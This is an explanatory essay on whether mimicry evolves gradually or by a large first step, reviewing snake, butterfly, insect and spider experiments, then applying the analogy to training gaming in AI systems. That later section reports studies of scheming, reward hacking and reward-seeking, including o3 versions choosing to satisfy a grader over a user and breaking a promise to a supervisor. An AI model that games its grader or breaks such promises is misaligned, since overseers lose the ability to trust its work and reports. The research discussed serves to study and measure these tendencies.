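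A useful experiment would offer birds two kinds of mimic that are equally far from the model overall. With four traits, one mimic could match the model's colour exactly and differ by 2 units in each of the other three traits, while the other differed by about 1.7 units in all four. Both would have a D² of 12, so a predator that weighed all traits equally would avoid them equally. If birds avoided the two equally often, colour could not be acting as a feature.

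Better protection for the first mimic would not be enough to confirm feature saltation, because birds might simply give colour more weight on a continuous scale, which is all that most of the experiments on salience establish. Feature saltation needs something closer to a boundary, with birds treating prey on one side as edible and prey on the other as unsuitable. To test for one, experimenters would have to vary the colour in small steps between ancestor and model while keeping everything else the same. If avoidance rose smoothly from the first step, a palatable species could evolve the new colour through Fisher's small changes, provided each step gained more protection than it lost in camouflage.

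## Field and laboratory tests of intermediate forms

If an adaptive valley separates camouflage from mimicry, animals with intermediate patterns should survive less often than either camouflaged animals or mimics. The most direct test is to expose intermediates to predators and count the losses. Kikuchi and Pfennig did this for the scarlet kingsnake, the harmless mimic of the eastern coral snake, and also tested whether the result depends on how common coral snakes are.

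### Clay snakes in two states

Researchers first had to work out what the kingsnake had evolved from. They scored the colours and patterns of all 31 species in its tribe from 0 (most camouflaged) to 2 (most like a coral snake), and mapped the scores onto a family tree. Every strong mimic was in one branch, and the earlier ancestors had scores close to zero. The last ancestor before mimicry probably looked much like today's eastern milksnake, which has dark blotches on a light background.

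Kikuchi and Pfennig then made three types of clay snake replica. One copied the eastern milksnake, another copied the scarlet kingsnake, and the third was the average of the two on each of 12 measurements of colour pattern. The intermediate was biologically possible, since it resembled two other living forms of milksnake.

They tied one replica of each kind to a single nail with fishing line, so that all three lay in similar surroundings, such as the edge of a log or a clump of grass. Each site had ten of these trios, about 75 metres apart. There were 13 sites in Florida and 13 in southern North Carolina, for a total of 780 replicas. Museum collections suggest that the ratio of coral snakes to scarlet kingsnakes is about six times higher in Florida. Most of the sites were in longleaf pine forest, so a camouflaged pattern should have worked about equally well in both states.

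After 30 to 36 days, they collected the replicas and looked for tooth and beak marks. They excluded 32 because of loss, fire or human interference. Predators had attacked 104 of the remaining 748, or 14 percent.

| | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Coral snakes | Common | Rare |
| Replicas analysed | 389 | 359 |
| Replicas attacked | 55 | 49 |
| Attacks on intermediates, compared with the other two kinds | No detectable difference (p > 0.9) | More (p = 0.05) |

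Kikuchi and Pfennig concluded that a fitness valley exists in North Carolina but not in Florida, so mimicry could evolve gradually where the model is abundant. This means that a valley cannot be assumed in every case, but they added that the kingsnake's mimicry could still have originated in two steps.

### What the snake results can support

The North Carolina result is borderline. By a rough calculation, predators there attacked about 22 intermediates, compared with about 16 expected if they had attacked all three kinds at the same rate. If two of those 22 attacks had fallen on other replicas, p would have been about 0.2, so the discarded replicas could affect the result. Each state started with 390 replicas, which means 31 of the 32 discarded came from North Carolina, and predators may have carried some of them off.

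In Florida, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero, but 55 attacks are too few for a precise estimate. The data are compatible with predators attacking intermediates from about 40 percent less often to about 70 percent more often than the other snakes. The upper end of that range is as large as the estimated excess in North Carolina.

The claim about abundance needs a difference between the two states, and Kikuchi and Pfennig analysed each state separately. Their Z scores, which give the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty, were 1.95 for North Carolina and −0.01 for Florida. Since the two samples were about equally large, the Z score for the difference between the states is roughly

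(1.95 + 0.01)/√2 = 1.39

which gives a p value of about 0.16. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, they would have needed 250 to 300 attacks in each state, around five times as many as they had.

A larger sample would not have solved every problem, because Florida and North Carolina differ in more than their coral snakes, and 13 sites within a state may share the same predators. A better test would use many regions along a gradient of coral snake abundance.

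The experiment also tested only the midpoint between camouflage and mimicry, so it could have missed a deeper part of the valley. In the wider version of the survival curve used earlier, an animal halfway to the model has a survival of 0.63, not far below the ancestor's 0.72, but one a quarter of the way has only 0.50. Losses are likely to be worst early in the route, because a slightly brighter snake may already be easier to see but still look nothing like a coral snake.

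Selection would not favour an intermediate form that was only as safe as its camouflaged ancestor. Fisher's hypothesis requires each small change toward mimicry to improve survival. Kikuchi and Pfennig compared the intermediate with the camouflaged and mimetic snakes combined, which is a reasonable way to test whether survival dips between the two forms. To test whether selection would start a camouflaged population toward mimicry, they would have had to compare slightly altered snakes with the camouflaged ancestor alone.

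Most of the attackers were mammals, including black bears and opossums. Birds rarely attacked. Mammals generally see fewer colours than birds do, and opossums forage mostly at night. The replicas were coated with enamel to reduce the smell of the clay, but an animal that found one in the dark may have bitten it regardless of its colours. Such attacks would make the attack rates on the three kinds of replica more similar than they would be if all the predators hunted by sight. This could hide a valley in Florida, though it makes the excess in North Carolina a little more impressive.

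The scarlet kingsnakes already living at the sites probably had the opposite effect, because harmless mimics weaken the protection of anything that looks like a coral snake. There were no such mimics when mimicry first evolved, so Kikuchi and Pfennig argued that a valley would have been even less likely then.

### When the model is common

Other evidence also suggests that the cone of protection is wider in Florida. Scarlet kingsnakes there vary more in colour pattern than those in southern North Carolina, which are more precise mimics. In an earlier field experiment in North Carolina, Harper and Pfennig found that predators attacked replicas of poor mimics more than replicas of good ones, although both broadly resembled coral snakes, as expected if rare coral snakes protect only close copies. The variation among living snakes is useful evidence because it does not depend on a few dozen bite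 marks, though it could have other causes.

Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, similarly compared two regions, using tropical butterflies. The model, *Adelpha iphiclus*, is probably distasteful, because its caterpillars feed on plants that are thought to be toxic. The mimic, *Adelpha serpa*, is probably palatable and looks almost identical except for slightly different white bands. The two are about equally common at a site in Costa Rica, but the model is much more common at a site in Ecuador.

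The team set out 500 paper butterflies of each species in each country for four days. In Costa Rica, birds attacked 56 of the mimics and 30 of the models. In Ecuador, they attacked 9 mimics and 10 models. The mimic therefore seemed to be as well protected as its model only where the model was more common.

The Costa Rican difference is fairly clear (p = 0.02), but Ecuador had only 19 attacks, so the true rate for mimics there could still be twice that for models. Finkbeiner and colleagues did not think low statistical power had affected their conclusion, because the model and a palatable control species each received a similar share of attacks in both countries. That suggests the birds behaved consistently, but a count of nine is still imprecise. Comparing the two countries directly gives a p value of about 0.16, the same as for the snakes.

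Neither study alone is convincing evidence that abundance widens the range of protection, but both point in the direction theory predicts. The butterfly results reveal little about how mimicry starts, because *A. serpa* is already an excellent mimic. Its losses show how steeply fitness falls near the model, but not whether there is a fitness valley farther away.

The snakes may also be an unusually favourable case for gradual evolution. A coral snake's bite can kill most predators, and many potential predators avoid its pattern without having to learn to. Kikuchi and Pfennig argued that a less dangerous model could also fill in a fitness valley if it were abundant enough. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

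### Between two warning patterns

The clearest field evidence for a valley comes from *Heliconius numata*, a Müllerian mimic whose colour forms depend on an inversion. Several forms live in the same place, each closely matching a different species of *Melinaea*. Butterflies with two different versions of the mimicry gene region usually look like one of the local forms, because one version is almost completely dominant, but crosses between some forms produce intermediate patterns.

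Arias, le Poul and colleagues (2016), in *Crossing fitness valleys*, photographed the wings of such intermediates and printed them on paper. At eight sites in northern Peru, they set out groups of five artificial butterflies with wax bodies. Each group had two local forms, an intermediate between them, a form from elsewhere and a camouflaged butterfly of another species. They collected the butterflies after 72 hours and looked for marks from beaks and jaws. Predators had attacked 268 of the 5,360 butterflies.

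Predators attacked the intermediates about twice as often as either local form, about as often as the foreign form, and more often than the camouflaged butterfly. So an intermediate gained little from looking partly like two patterns that local predators knew, and its bright colours made it less safe than a camouflaged insect.

The average covers five intermediates. Predators attacked two of them significantly more than the local form each most resembled. They also attacked two others more, but those differences were not significant. They did not attack the fifth more, perhaps because it was tested where lowland and mountain forms mix and predators know more patterns.

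Arias and colleagues therefore measured how different the patterns were. When they counted only the areas of wing that differed, resemblance did not predict attacks. When they also estimated how visible the colour differences would be to birds, intermediates closer to a local form were attacked less. One intermediate differed from a local form mainly by a yellow band on the fore wing. The band is small but contrasts strongly with the black around it, so a bird may see it as a large change. This fits the idea that one conspicuous trait can matter more than the rest of the pattern.

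These results support both parts of the two-step hypothesis. An intermediate far from either pattern does badly, so a rare mutant would need a large change to reach safety. Once the mutant looks enough like a protected form for predators to confuse the two, further improvements increase its protection. Arias and colleagues drew the same conclusion, though the relationship between resemblance and attacks is based on only eight comparisons.

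Intermediates also did better when the two local forms were similar to each other. Fitness valleys between similar warning patterns therefore seem shallower, as Turner assumed when he limited large jumps to species with very different patterns. But an intermediate between two similar forms usually resembles both, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of the forms' similarity to each other from the effect of the intermediate's similarity to them.

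The Peruvian experiment is strong evidence that a rare intermediate would do badly, but it does not show whether a population could evolve gradually through the same range of patterns over thousands of generations. Fisher could still object that a rare intermediate is the wrong test, because in his account predators learn each new pattern as the whole population slowly changes.

### Printed insects between a fly and a wasp

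Living species and their crosses provide only some of the intermediates that an experimenter might want. *How 3D-Printed Insects, Curious Birds and Clever Spiders* describes how Christopher Taylor, Tom Reader, John Skelhorn and Francis Gilbert worked with two engineers at the University of Nottingham to develop a way to print life-sized insects in accurate colour, including combinations of colour and shape that do not exist in nature. They could produce a series of steps from a fly to a wasp by blending three-dimensional images of the two.

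Taylor and colleagues measured protection at several degrees of resemblance, rather than at one midpoint, in 3,071 presentations. The great tits' first responses roughly followed the degree of resemblance. This favours gradual evolution, because a series of small changes toward the wasp would have reduced the risk from an inexperienced bird.

After practice, the birds still avoided the 75 percent wasp more than insects at 50 percent or less. If most birds are experienced, changes in the first half of the series may therefore bring little benefit, and a mutation would have to move the insect much farther along the series before selection noticeably favoured it. How far depends partly on how often birds meet the imitations and learn that they are edible.

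An intermediate form's protection depends partly on which traits change. Since the birds discriminated best by colour and size, an insect with the wrong colour should lose protection faster than one with slightly wrong stripes. Where the less discriminating crab spiders and mantises are the main predators, even a crude likeness may be useful.

All of this concerns the side of the valley nearest the model. With every printed insect in full view, the test left out the advantage of camouflage, which can be large. Suppose that the risk to an insect is the chance that a bird notices it multiplied by the chance that the bird then attacks. With invented figures:

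| Resemblance to the wasp | Chance that a bird notices it | Chance that the bird then attacks | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 25 percent | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 50 percent | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 75 percent | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 100 percent | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The third column falls at every step, as it might in an experiment with dishes. But the total risk more than triples before it starts to fall, and an insect that is 75 percent wasp-like is still in more danger than its camouflaged ancestor. If the ancestor had already been conspicuous, perhaps because it fed on open flowers, the second column would be 1.00 throughout and there would be no fitness valley. The same graded response from birds is therefore compatible with either history.

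The clay snakes lay among logs and grass, so the counts of bite marks reflected both the chance that a predator found a snake and the chance that it attacked once it had. The snake experiment therefore covered both chances but tested only one intermediate form, whereas the printed-insect experiment tested many intermediates but covered only the chance of attack after detection. Placing a full series of printed insects on leaves and bark, where birds had to search for them, would cover both chances across many intermediates.

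### Ant-mimicking spiders

Family trees can supplement experiments on present-day survival by indicating whether intermediates existed in the past. Kelly, Derkarabetian and colleagues (2025), in *Batesian Mimicry Converges toward Inaccuracy in Myrmecomorphic Spiders*, reconstructed the history of ant mimicry in two groups that evolved it independently. They built trees from the DNA of 204 jumping spiders and 91 sac spiders, and scored each specimen on nine antlike traits, including thin legs, a long body, constrictions that resemble an ant's waist, and markings that create the illusion of one.

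The overall score is the average of the nine. Kelly and colleagues classed spiders scoring below 0.15 as non-mimics, those scoring from 0.15 to below 0.30 as inaccurate mimics, and those scoring 0.30 or more as accurate mimics. The jumping spiders averaged 0.31 and the sac spiders 0.18. *Myrmecium bifasciatum* was the only sac spider classed as an accurate mimic.

In both groups, moderately accurate mimics seem to have descended from less accurate ones. Among the jumping spiders, accurate mimics descended from moderately accurate ones. Different traits changed at different times, and Kelly and colleagues concluded that accurate mimicry evolved gradually.

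They had expected inaccurate mimics to be evolving toward accuracy, but found that lineages often lost accuracy again. In the best-fitting models, a lineage's score varies at random but tends to return to an optimum, which was between 0.15 and 0.18 for the jumping spiders and between 0.13 and 0.15 for the sac spiders. By their definitions, species with these scores are very poor mimics or hardly mimics at all. The pull toward the optimum was fairly strong, covering half the remaining distance in about a fifth to a quarter of the tree's history. In that time, a lineage with a score of 0.40 and an optimum of 0.17 would fall to about 0.29 on average.

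One likely reason is that an ant's shape has disadvantages for a spider. A narrow abdomen leaves less room for eggs, and a constricted front section may interfere with jumping and limit brain size. So the second step, refinement, can later be undone, and it continues only while the extra protection outweighs these disadvantages.

The spiders are good evidence against Punnett's view that a mimic is complete from the start, but much weaker evidence against a large first step. The two-step hypothesis also predicts that accurate mimics descend from inaccurate ones, since it requires the first mutation to produce only a rough likeness. The large first step would be the change from a non-mimic to an inaccurate mimic, and none of the 204 jumping spiders counted as a non-mimic.

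The scoring also makes a large first step hard to detect. Because the score averages nine traits, a change from zero to the maximum in one of them raises it by only 0.11. A pale band that makes the abdomen look divided raises it by less than 0.04. If birds use such a band to tell ants from spiders, a mutation that produced it would be a major one in Turner's sense, but it would score as a small adjustment.

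### How finely a family tree can resolve the steps

The reconstruction method also tends to fill in intermediate stages. Kelly and colleagues assumed from the outset that accurate ant mimicry evolved gradually, because it involves so many changes in body shape. The equations they used to estimate ancestors also describe continuous change. Suppose two sister species have scores of 0.16 and 0.40 and are equally distant from their common ancestor, and nothing else is known about the group. Under simple random change, the best estimate of the ancestor's score is 0.28, which would make it a moderately accurate mimic. But the ancestor may have had a score of 0.16, with one descendant later changing abruptly, in which case the moderately accurate mimic never existed.

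Sampling more species helps, because a living moderate mimic in the right part of the tree shows that such a form can survive. The nearest relative of *M. bifasciatum* in the sample is a poor mimic, separated from it by a long branch. Kelly and colleagues thought that *M. bifasciatum* had probably evolved gradually and that they had not sampled the species in between, but accepted that a sudden change was also possible.

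The kingsnake reconstruction has a similar bias. Kikuchi and Pfennig's method selects the history with the smallest sum of squared changes. A single change from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the sum, while two successive changes of 1 add only 2. The method therefore favors spreading a change over several branches when possible. This does not undermine their use of the tree to show that the ancestor was camouflaged, but it means the tree cannot show how suddenly the rings appeared.

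In *Gradual and contingent evolutionary emergence of leaf mimicry in butterfly wing patterns*, Suzuki, Tomita and Sezutsu (2014) avoided this bias by treating each part of a pattern as a separate trait. They studied *Kallima* butterflies, which look like dead leaves when they close their wings. Dark lines on the wings resemble a leaf's midrib and side veins. Goldschmidt had argued that this pattern must have arisen suddenly, without intermediate forms.

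The basic lines and spots of *Kallima* butterflies also occur in related butterflies that do not look like leaves. Suzuki and colleagues compared two *Kallima* species with 45 relatives and recorded whether each of 11 features was in its leaf-like state, such as whether a particular line was straight or an eyespot had almost disappeared. They then estimated the patterns of four successive ancestors, labelled A to D.

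Ancestor A did not look like a leaf. By B, one spot on the hind wing had faded and one line there had straightened. By C, three more features had changed, and by D all 11 features were leaf-like. The complete pattern therefore did not appear in a single leap, contrary to Goldschmidt's claim.

But at least five of the 11 changes fall between C and D, and the tree alone cannot show whether they happened together or one after another. Suzuki and colleagues also tested whether some features tended to change only after others had. Of the 55 possible pairs, 13 showed some preferred order, and the evidence was strong for four. For example, one line near the edge of the fore wing seems to have become straight before it bent in the leaf-like direction. This suggests that the last changes did not all happen at once, although some other species acquired the same features in a different order.

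Each feature had only two possible states, which also hides the size of the individual steps. A line that became straight would count as one change whether it took one mutation or fifty, so a gradual change can look like a jump. Continuous scores have the opposite problem, since they tend to make a jump look gradual. Neither method can identify a single mutation, because one branch of a tree may represent hundreds of thousands of generations.

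The leaf butterflies also differ from the other cases because they imitate an object. Predators ignore leaves because leaves are not food, and they don't have to learn this from a bad meal. A partial leaf pattern may still be good camouflage, whereas a camouflaged insect becomes easier to see as it evolves into a wasp mimic. There is therefore less reason to expect a valley for *Kallima*, and its gradual history is weak evidence about brightly coloured mimics.

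Suzuki and colleagues could not explain how the intermediates survived. They suggested that a predator searching a large area has little time to examine each object and may overlook even a poor imitation of a leaf. Their reconstructions of intermediates B and C are detailed enough to test this. Experimenters could print the patterns of B, C, ancestor A and a modern *Kallima* on paper wings, set them out in a forest, and see whether birds find the intermediates more often than the ancestor.

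## Whether training gaming in AI systems could begin with a jump

Fisher's gradual hypothesis requires each small change toward mimicry to improve an insect's chances of survival. Developers train most AI systems by gradient descent, which also proceeds by small changes. It adjusts a system's weights, the numbers that control its behaviour, in the direction that would have earned a better score. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considered whether such training could turn an ordinary system into a deceptive one, and noted a difficulty much like the one Bennett raised about insects in the 1870s. Each small step toward deception would have to improve the score.

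If no such series of steps exists, a deceptive strategy might still begin with a jump and improve afterwards. To match the two-step hypothesis, a half-formed version of the strategy must earn less reward than no deception, a large change of strategy must be possible, a crude version must already earn more reward than no deception, and later training must refine it. Nobody seems to have compared AI training with the evolution of mimicry in this way, so the analogy is untested.

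### What counts as training gaming

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts tasks, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that score higher more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI system or a program that runs tests.

Carlsmith defines a training gamer as a system that understands how its developers train it and aims at the reward for the current episode, which is roughly one attempt at a task. A system can score highly without gaming its training. If two systems write the same correct code, one because it has learned to solve programming problems and the other because it has worked out what the tests will check, only the second is a training gamer.

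Reward hacking means earning reward through actions that the developers did not intend, and it can happen without training gaming. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an AI system that played a boat-racing game. It circled and crashed into targets to collect points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader. Meinke also describes the reverse, training gaming without reward hacking. A system notices that it could fake a pass on its tests, but it does the work as its developers intended because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it, which is not the reason they hoped for.

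Scheming is a kind of training gaming in which a system seeks reward to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for advanced, goal-directed systems trained by standard methods. A system can also game its training only for the score, and the comparison with mimicry applies whatever the purpose.

### Matching the parts

| In mimicry | In training |
|---|---|
| The model, a defended species | The behaviour that developers intend |
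| The mimic | A system that produces rewarded behaviour because it aims at reward |
| Predators | The grader |
| Generalization | The grader's failure to tell intended behaviour from something like it |
| A major mutation | An episode in which the system tries a very different strategy |
| Modifiers | Later changes that make the system better at judging what the grader rewards |

Some of these pairs fit badly. Batesian mimics do best while they are rare, but a program that runs tests scores the thousandth cheat the same as the first. Developers may notice a cheat once it is common and change the grader, but within a single training run, usually nothing stops a successful strategy from taking over completely.

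Natural selection also works on a population of insects, while gradient descent changes one system and keeps no mutants. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, get round this by treating everything the system might produce as the population. An update makes some outputs more likely and others less, much as selection changes the proportions of different butterflies. From this they derive the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average level of a trait changes between generations:

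ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

T is the average level of the trait, s is how much of it a given output shows, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. The last term covers changes in the trait score of an unchanged output, so it is zero for any trait an observer can read directly from the output. Suppose 1 percent of a system's outputs show some habit, and an update makes those outputs 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is then half a percentage point, and the habit rises to 1.5 percent of outputs.

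The equation does not require the habit to cause the reward. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with the long-tailed widowbird, an African species in which long-tailed males also tend to show other signs of fitness. They say a trait "hitchhikes" if training amplifies it only because it tends to occur in outputs that score well for other reasons. Training gaming could begin this way if, for instance, a system also tended to mention the grader when it reasoned more carefully. The first black swallowtails may likewise have spread for a reason unrelated to mimicry.

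### Whether half-formed gaming does worse than none

Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect an obstacle like the adaptive valley, though both apply mainly to scheming. A schemer has to work out that a high score serves its distant goal, and this extra reasoning may lower the score. Also, before a system understands that it is in training, it will lose reward whenever it acts on a goal that conflicts with its task, so training will tend to remove the goal. A system that has the schemer's goal but lacks its understanding resembles the half-changed insect that has lost its camouflage but does not yet deceive predators. Carlsmith allows, however, that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning could be too small to matter.

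Simple training gaming involves no distant goal, so a valley would have to come from something else, such as bad guesses about the grader. In an invented example, a system earns reward on 60 percent of tasks if it just attempts them. If it tries to meet the grader's standards, it succeeds 90 percent of the time when it guesses them correctly. The table compares two assumptions about wrong guesses. In one, a wrong guess spoils the attempt and leaves a 30 percent chance of success. In the other, the system still does the task in the ordinary way, but the time it spends guessing lowers its chance of success on every task by 2 percentage points.

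| Share of guesses that are right | Success if wrong guesses spoil the attempt | Success if guessing only takes time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 30 percent | 58 percent |
| 10 percent | 36 percent | 61 percent |
| 30 percent | 48 percent | 67 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 73 percent |
| 70 percent | 72 percent | 79 percent |

If wrong guesses spoil the attempt, a system that slowly improved at guessing would score below 60 percent until half its guesses were right, and training would discourage guessing long before then. If guessing only takes time, it is worthwhile once about 7 percent of guesses are right. The second assumption seems to fit most coding tasks better, because thinking about the tests rarely stops a system from also solving the problem.

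The landscape may also be flat. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a system that does what its developers intend and one that aims at reward behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Training then cannot favour either, unless the extra reasoning needed to aim at reward is a disadvantage, and a system could drift from one to the other.

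No experiment has traced how reward changes as a system goes from ignoring its grader to gaming it. The nearest evidence, which Højmark and colleagues take from documents by the AI company Anthropic, concerns two of its systems. Versions of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training speculated about what a hypothetical grader probably checked and adjusted their work to suit. When Anthropic interfered with the internal activity that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the system's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Attention to graders was therefore earning reward in Fable 5, but this doesn't show whether slight attention would have done so, just as a finished mimic's protection doesn't show whether a slight resemblance would have helped. To look for a valley, experimenters would have to weaken or strengthen that activity by degrees in versions saved early in training, and see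 whether a little attention to the grader earned less reward than none.

### How a large change could arise

A butterfly needs a mutation or a new combination of genes to have a very different pattern from its parents, but an AI system can try something very different without any change to its weights. It chooses its words partly at random, so its responses to the same request vary.

The more responses training samples, the rarer a strategy can be and still catch on. In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues made 100 updates, each based on eight responses to each of 16 questions, for a total of 12,800 responses. A strategy that occurs in one response in 1,000 would appear about 13 times in such a run, while one that occurs in one response in a million would have only about a 1 percent chance of appearing. Commercial training runs are far larger, so they can reward much rarer strategies. A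 strategy can also survive a failed attempt more easily than a new mutation can survive its carrier's early death, because the system can try the strategy again as long as its probability stays high enough.

Soubki and colleagues used a training method that scores a group of responses to each question and makes those above the group's average more likely. If seven honest attempts fail and one attempt at gaming succeeds, the method strongly reinforces the gaming, but if all eight succeed, it reinforces none of them. Gaming therefore increases most on tasks that the system can rarely do honestly.

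A response can also contain a long chain of reasoning, so a system can devise a new strategy within a single episode. Højmark and colleagues give a selected example from a late training version of OpenAI's o3, a system that reasons in writing before it answers. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The system noticed the conflict and decided to satisfy the grader. Each part of that strategy would be useless without the others, but the system did not need a separate update for each. Natural selection has no equivalent, because a mimic cannot work out what a bird will avoid.

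The strategy also doesn't have to be new. Before reinforcement learning, AI systems of this kind learn from huge amounts of human writing, including accounts of people who study only what will be on the exam. A system that applies such an account to its own grader resembles the *Heliconius* butterflies that acquired another species' pattern through hybridization more than it resembles a butterfly with a lucky mutation. It starts with a strategy that was refined elsewhere, so its first version may already be quite good.

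A jump is possible for these reasons, but so is a gradual route. All of a system's outputs depend on the same weights, so rewarding one habit can make related ones more likely even if training has never sampled them. A system might first learn to read the tests supplied with a task, then to guess at tests it cannot see, and finally to think about graders in general.

Chance could have a large influence on which strategy catches on. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a small AI system, Qwen3.5-2B, scored its own answers and learned from the scores. All 60 runs started with the same system and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, but each ended somewhat differently. Some systems professed love for the universe, one said its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10", and others claimed to be different AI systems. Half of the runs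 asked for the score in different words, but the results also varied among runs that used the same wording. Training had evidently amplified small chance differences in the system's early answers. However, the project probably exaggerates the role of chance in ordinary training, because a system that sets its own standard can settle on almost anything, while an outside grader rewards the same behaviour in every run.

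Even a jump to a strategy that earns high reward might not produce a system that cares about reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes aiming at reward as one of several related motives that training would favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Whether a crude version pays

Soubki and colleagues' main experiment shows how a very simple strategy can spread. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, another small system, to answer arithmetic questions with four answer choices. Except in a control run, each question came with a suggestion attributed to another person. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The system earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not they agreed with the suggestion.

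To measure how far the system relied on suggestions, they gave it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checked whether its answer changed with the suggestion. Systems trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. This is easy to explain for a system that could only guess, because it would be right 25 percent of the time by guessing among four options and 50 percent of the time by following suggestions that were right half the time.

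Following suggestions is not training gaming, since it requires no understanding of the grader. But the result shows that a crude shortcut can take over even if it is wrong half the time. The estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes, but the equation is true by definition for a trait of this kind, whether the trait spreads quickly or slowly. The match therefore mainly confirms that the researchers had sampled enough responses to estimate the terms.

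A crude version of training gaming may also have the advantage of working on many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out equations for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The equations predict that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes, split evenly among the kinds of task it covers. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them is practised in 1,000 episodes, and with 1,000 kinds, it is practised in ten. A strategy that carries over perfectly is practised in all 10,000 either way. It could therefore become more common than the specialized tricks even if it was initially worse on each kind of task than a trick specialized for that task would eventually have become.

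### Sudden spread without a large step

Selection can make gaming common late in a training run after it has been almost absent for most of the run, even if the gaming strategy itself never changes. A graph with this pattern therefore does not by itself show that gaming began with a jump.

Let p be the share of episodes in which a system uses the gaming strategy. The log-odds of gaming are ln[p/(1 − p)], which is −6.9 when p is 0.1 percent, −2.2 when it is 10 percent and 2.2 when it is 90 percent. Suppose that each update multiplies the probability of each strategy by exp(η × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If gaming earns an average reward of a and other strategies earn b, the log-odds of gaming rise by η(a − b) per update. With η = 0.5 and a − b = 0.2, they rise by 0.1 at every update.

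| Update | Episodes with the strategy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percent |
| 20 | 0.7 percent |
| 47 | 10 percent |
| 60 | 29 percent |
| 80 | 75 percent |
| 91 | 90 percent |

The strategy takes 47 updates to go from 0.1 to 10 percent of episodes, and only 44 more to go from 10 to 90 percent. Tests at updates 0, 50 and 100 would show the strategy in 0.1, 13 and 96 percent of episodes, although every update raised the log-odds by the same amount.

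Real training can be slower at the start, because it reinforces a strategy only when the model samples it, which is rare at first. In the simplest form of gradient-based reinforcement learning, a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of using the strategy. If p is the probability of using it, each update raises the log-odds by an average amount proportional to p(1 − p). If that amount is 0.1 when p is 50 percent, going from 0.1 to 10 percent takes about 2,500 updates, while going from 10 to 90 percent takes only about 66. A graph of p would be nearly flat for most of the run and then rise steeply.

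The way a system chooses its actions can make the change look even more abrupt. In the example with the steady rise, p goes from 49.8 percent at update 69 to 52.3 percent at update 70. A system that always took its most probable option would go from never using the strategy to always using it, even though its weights had changed only slightly and the strategy itself had not changed.

A mutation can be major in Turner's sense whether it spreads quickly or slowly. Similarly, whether gaming began with a jump in training depends on how different the first successful gaming episode was from the system's earlier behavior, and how much worse the intermediate strategies would have scored. Checking this requires examples of those episodes, a way to score partial versions of the strategy, and frequent measurements of how common gaming is.

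### How o3's behaviour changed during training

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured what they call reward-seeking, the extent to which a system's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. The term is broader than training gaming, because the grader can also be a test or a monitor outside training. They studied versions of o3 saved at four points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the system's capabilities and included no safety training.

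The researchers changed the system's beliefs by training copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. Simply telling the system what a grader would reward could have failed, because a capable system might recognise the statement as a test. Reading the system's reasoning would not have been enough either, because AI systems can take graders into account without saying so.

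In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and another authority preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A system that cares about the grader should use whichever style the grader rewards. The researchers needed the opposing authority because, in earlier trials, systems that had learned one authority's preference often inferred that others shared it.

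They used three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Testing every style with every pair of authorities and both versions of the documents required 36 copies of each saved version of o3. On average across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the earliest and latest saved versions, whichever authority opposed the grader. When neither authority was the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

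They also tested honesty. To get permission to use an editing tool, the system had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It could then break its promise or leave the task unfinished. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40 | 87 |
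| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24 | 9 |
| Difference | 16 | 78 |

A test in which the system could falsify reports gave a similar result. Each promise-breaking figure is based on about 300 attempts, so the difference is too large to be sampling error. Each figure comes from a single trained copy, but when the researchers repeated a different setting five times on another system, the final results varied by only 4 percentage points. They examined several other explanations, including that later versions remembered the documents better, and found none adequate.

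The experiment does not show how reward-seeking began. Four saved versions are too few to distinguish a sudden rise from a steady one, as the log-odds example shows, and the early version was already somewhat sensitive to the grader. In separate tests, explicit reasoning about graders appeared in 30 to 32 percent of cases for both the earliest and latest versions. If the first gaming episodes occurred in this run, they must therefore have happened before the earliest version was saved.

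The increase was also uneven. It was strong in short programming tasks and in the test with the promise, but smaller and less certain in two other coding tests. If o3 had made one change of strategy that applied everywhere, the increase might have been similar in all of them. Separate habits learned on different kinds of task would explain the unevenness better, as would a failure to recall the documents in some tests, which Højmark and colleagues also consider possible.

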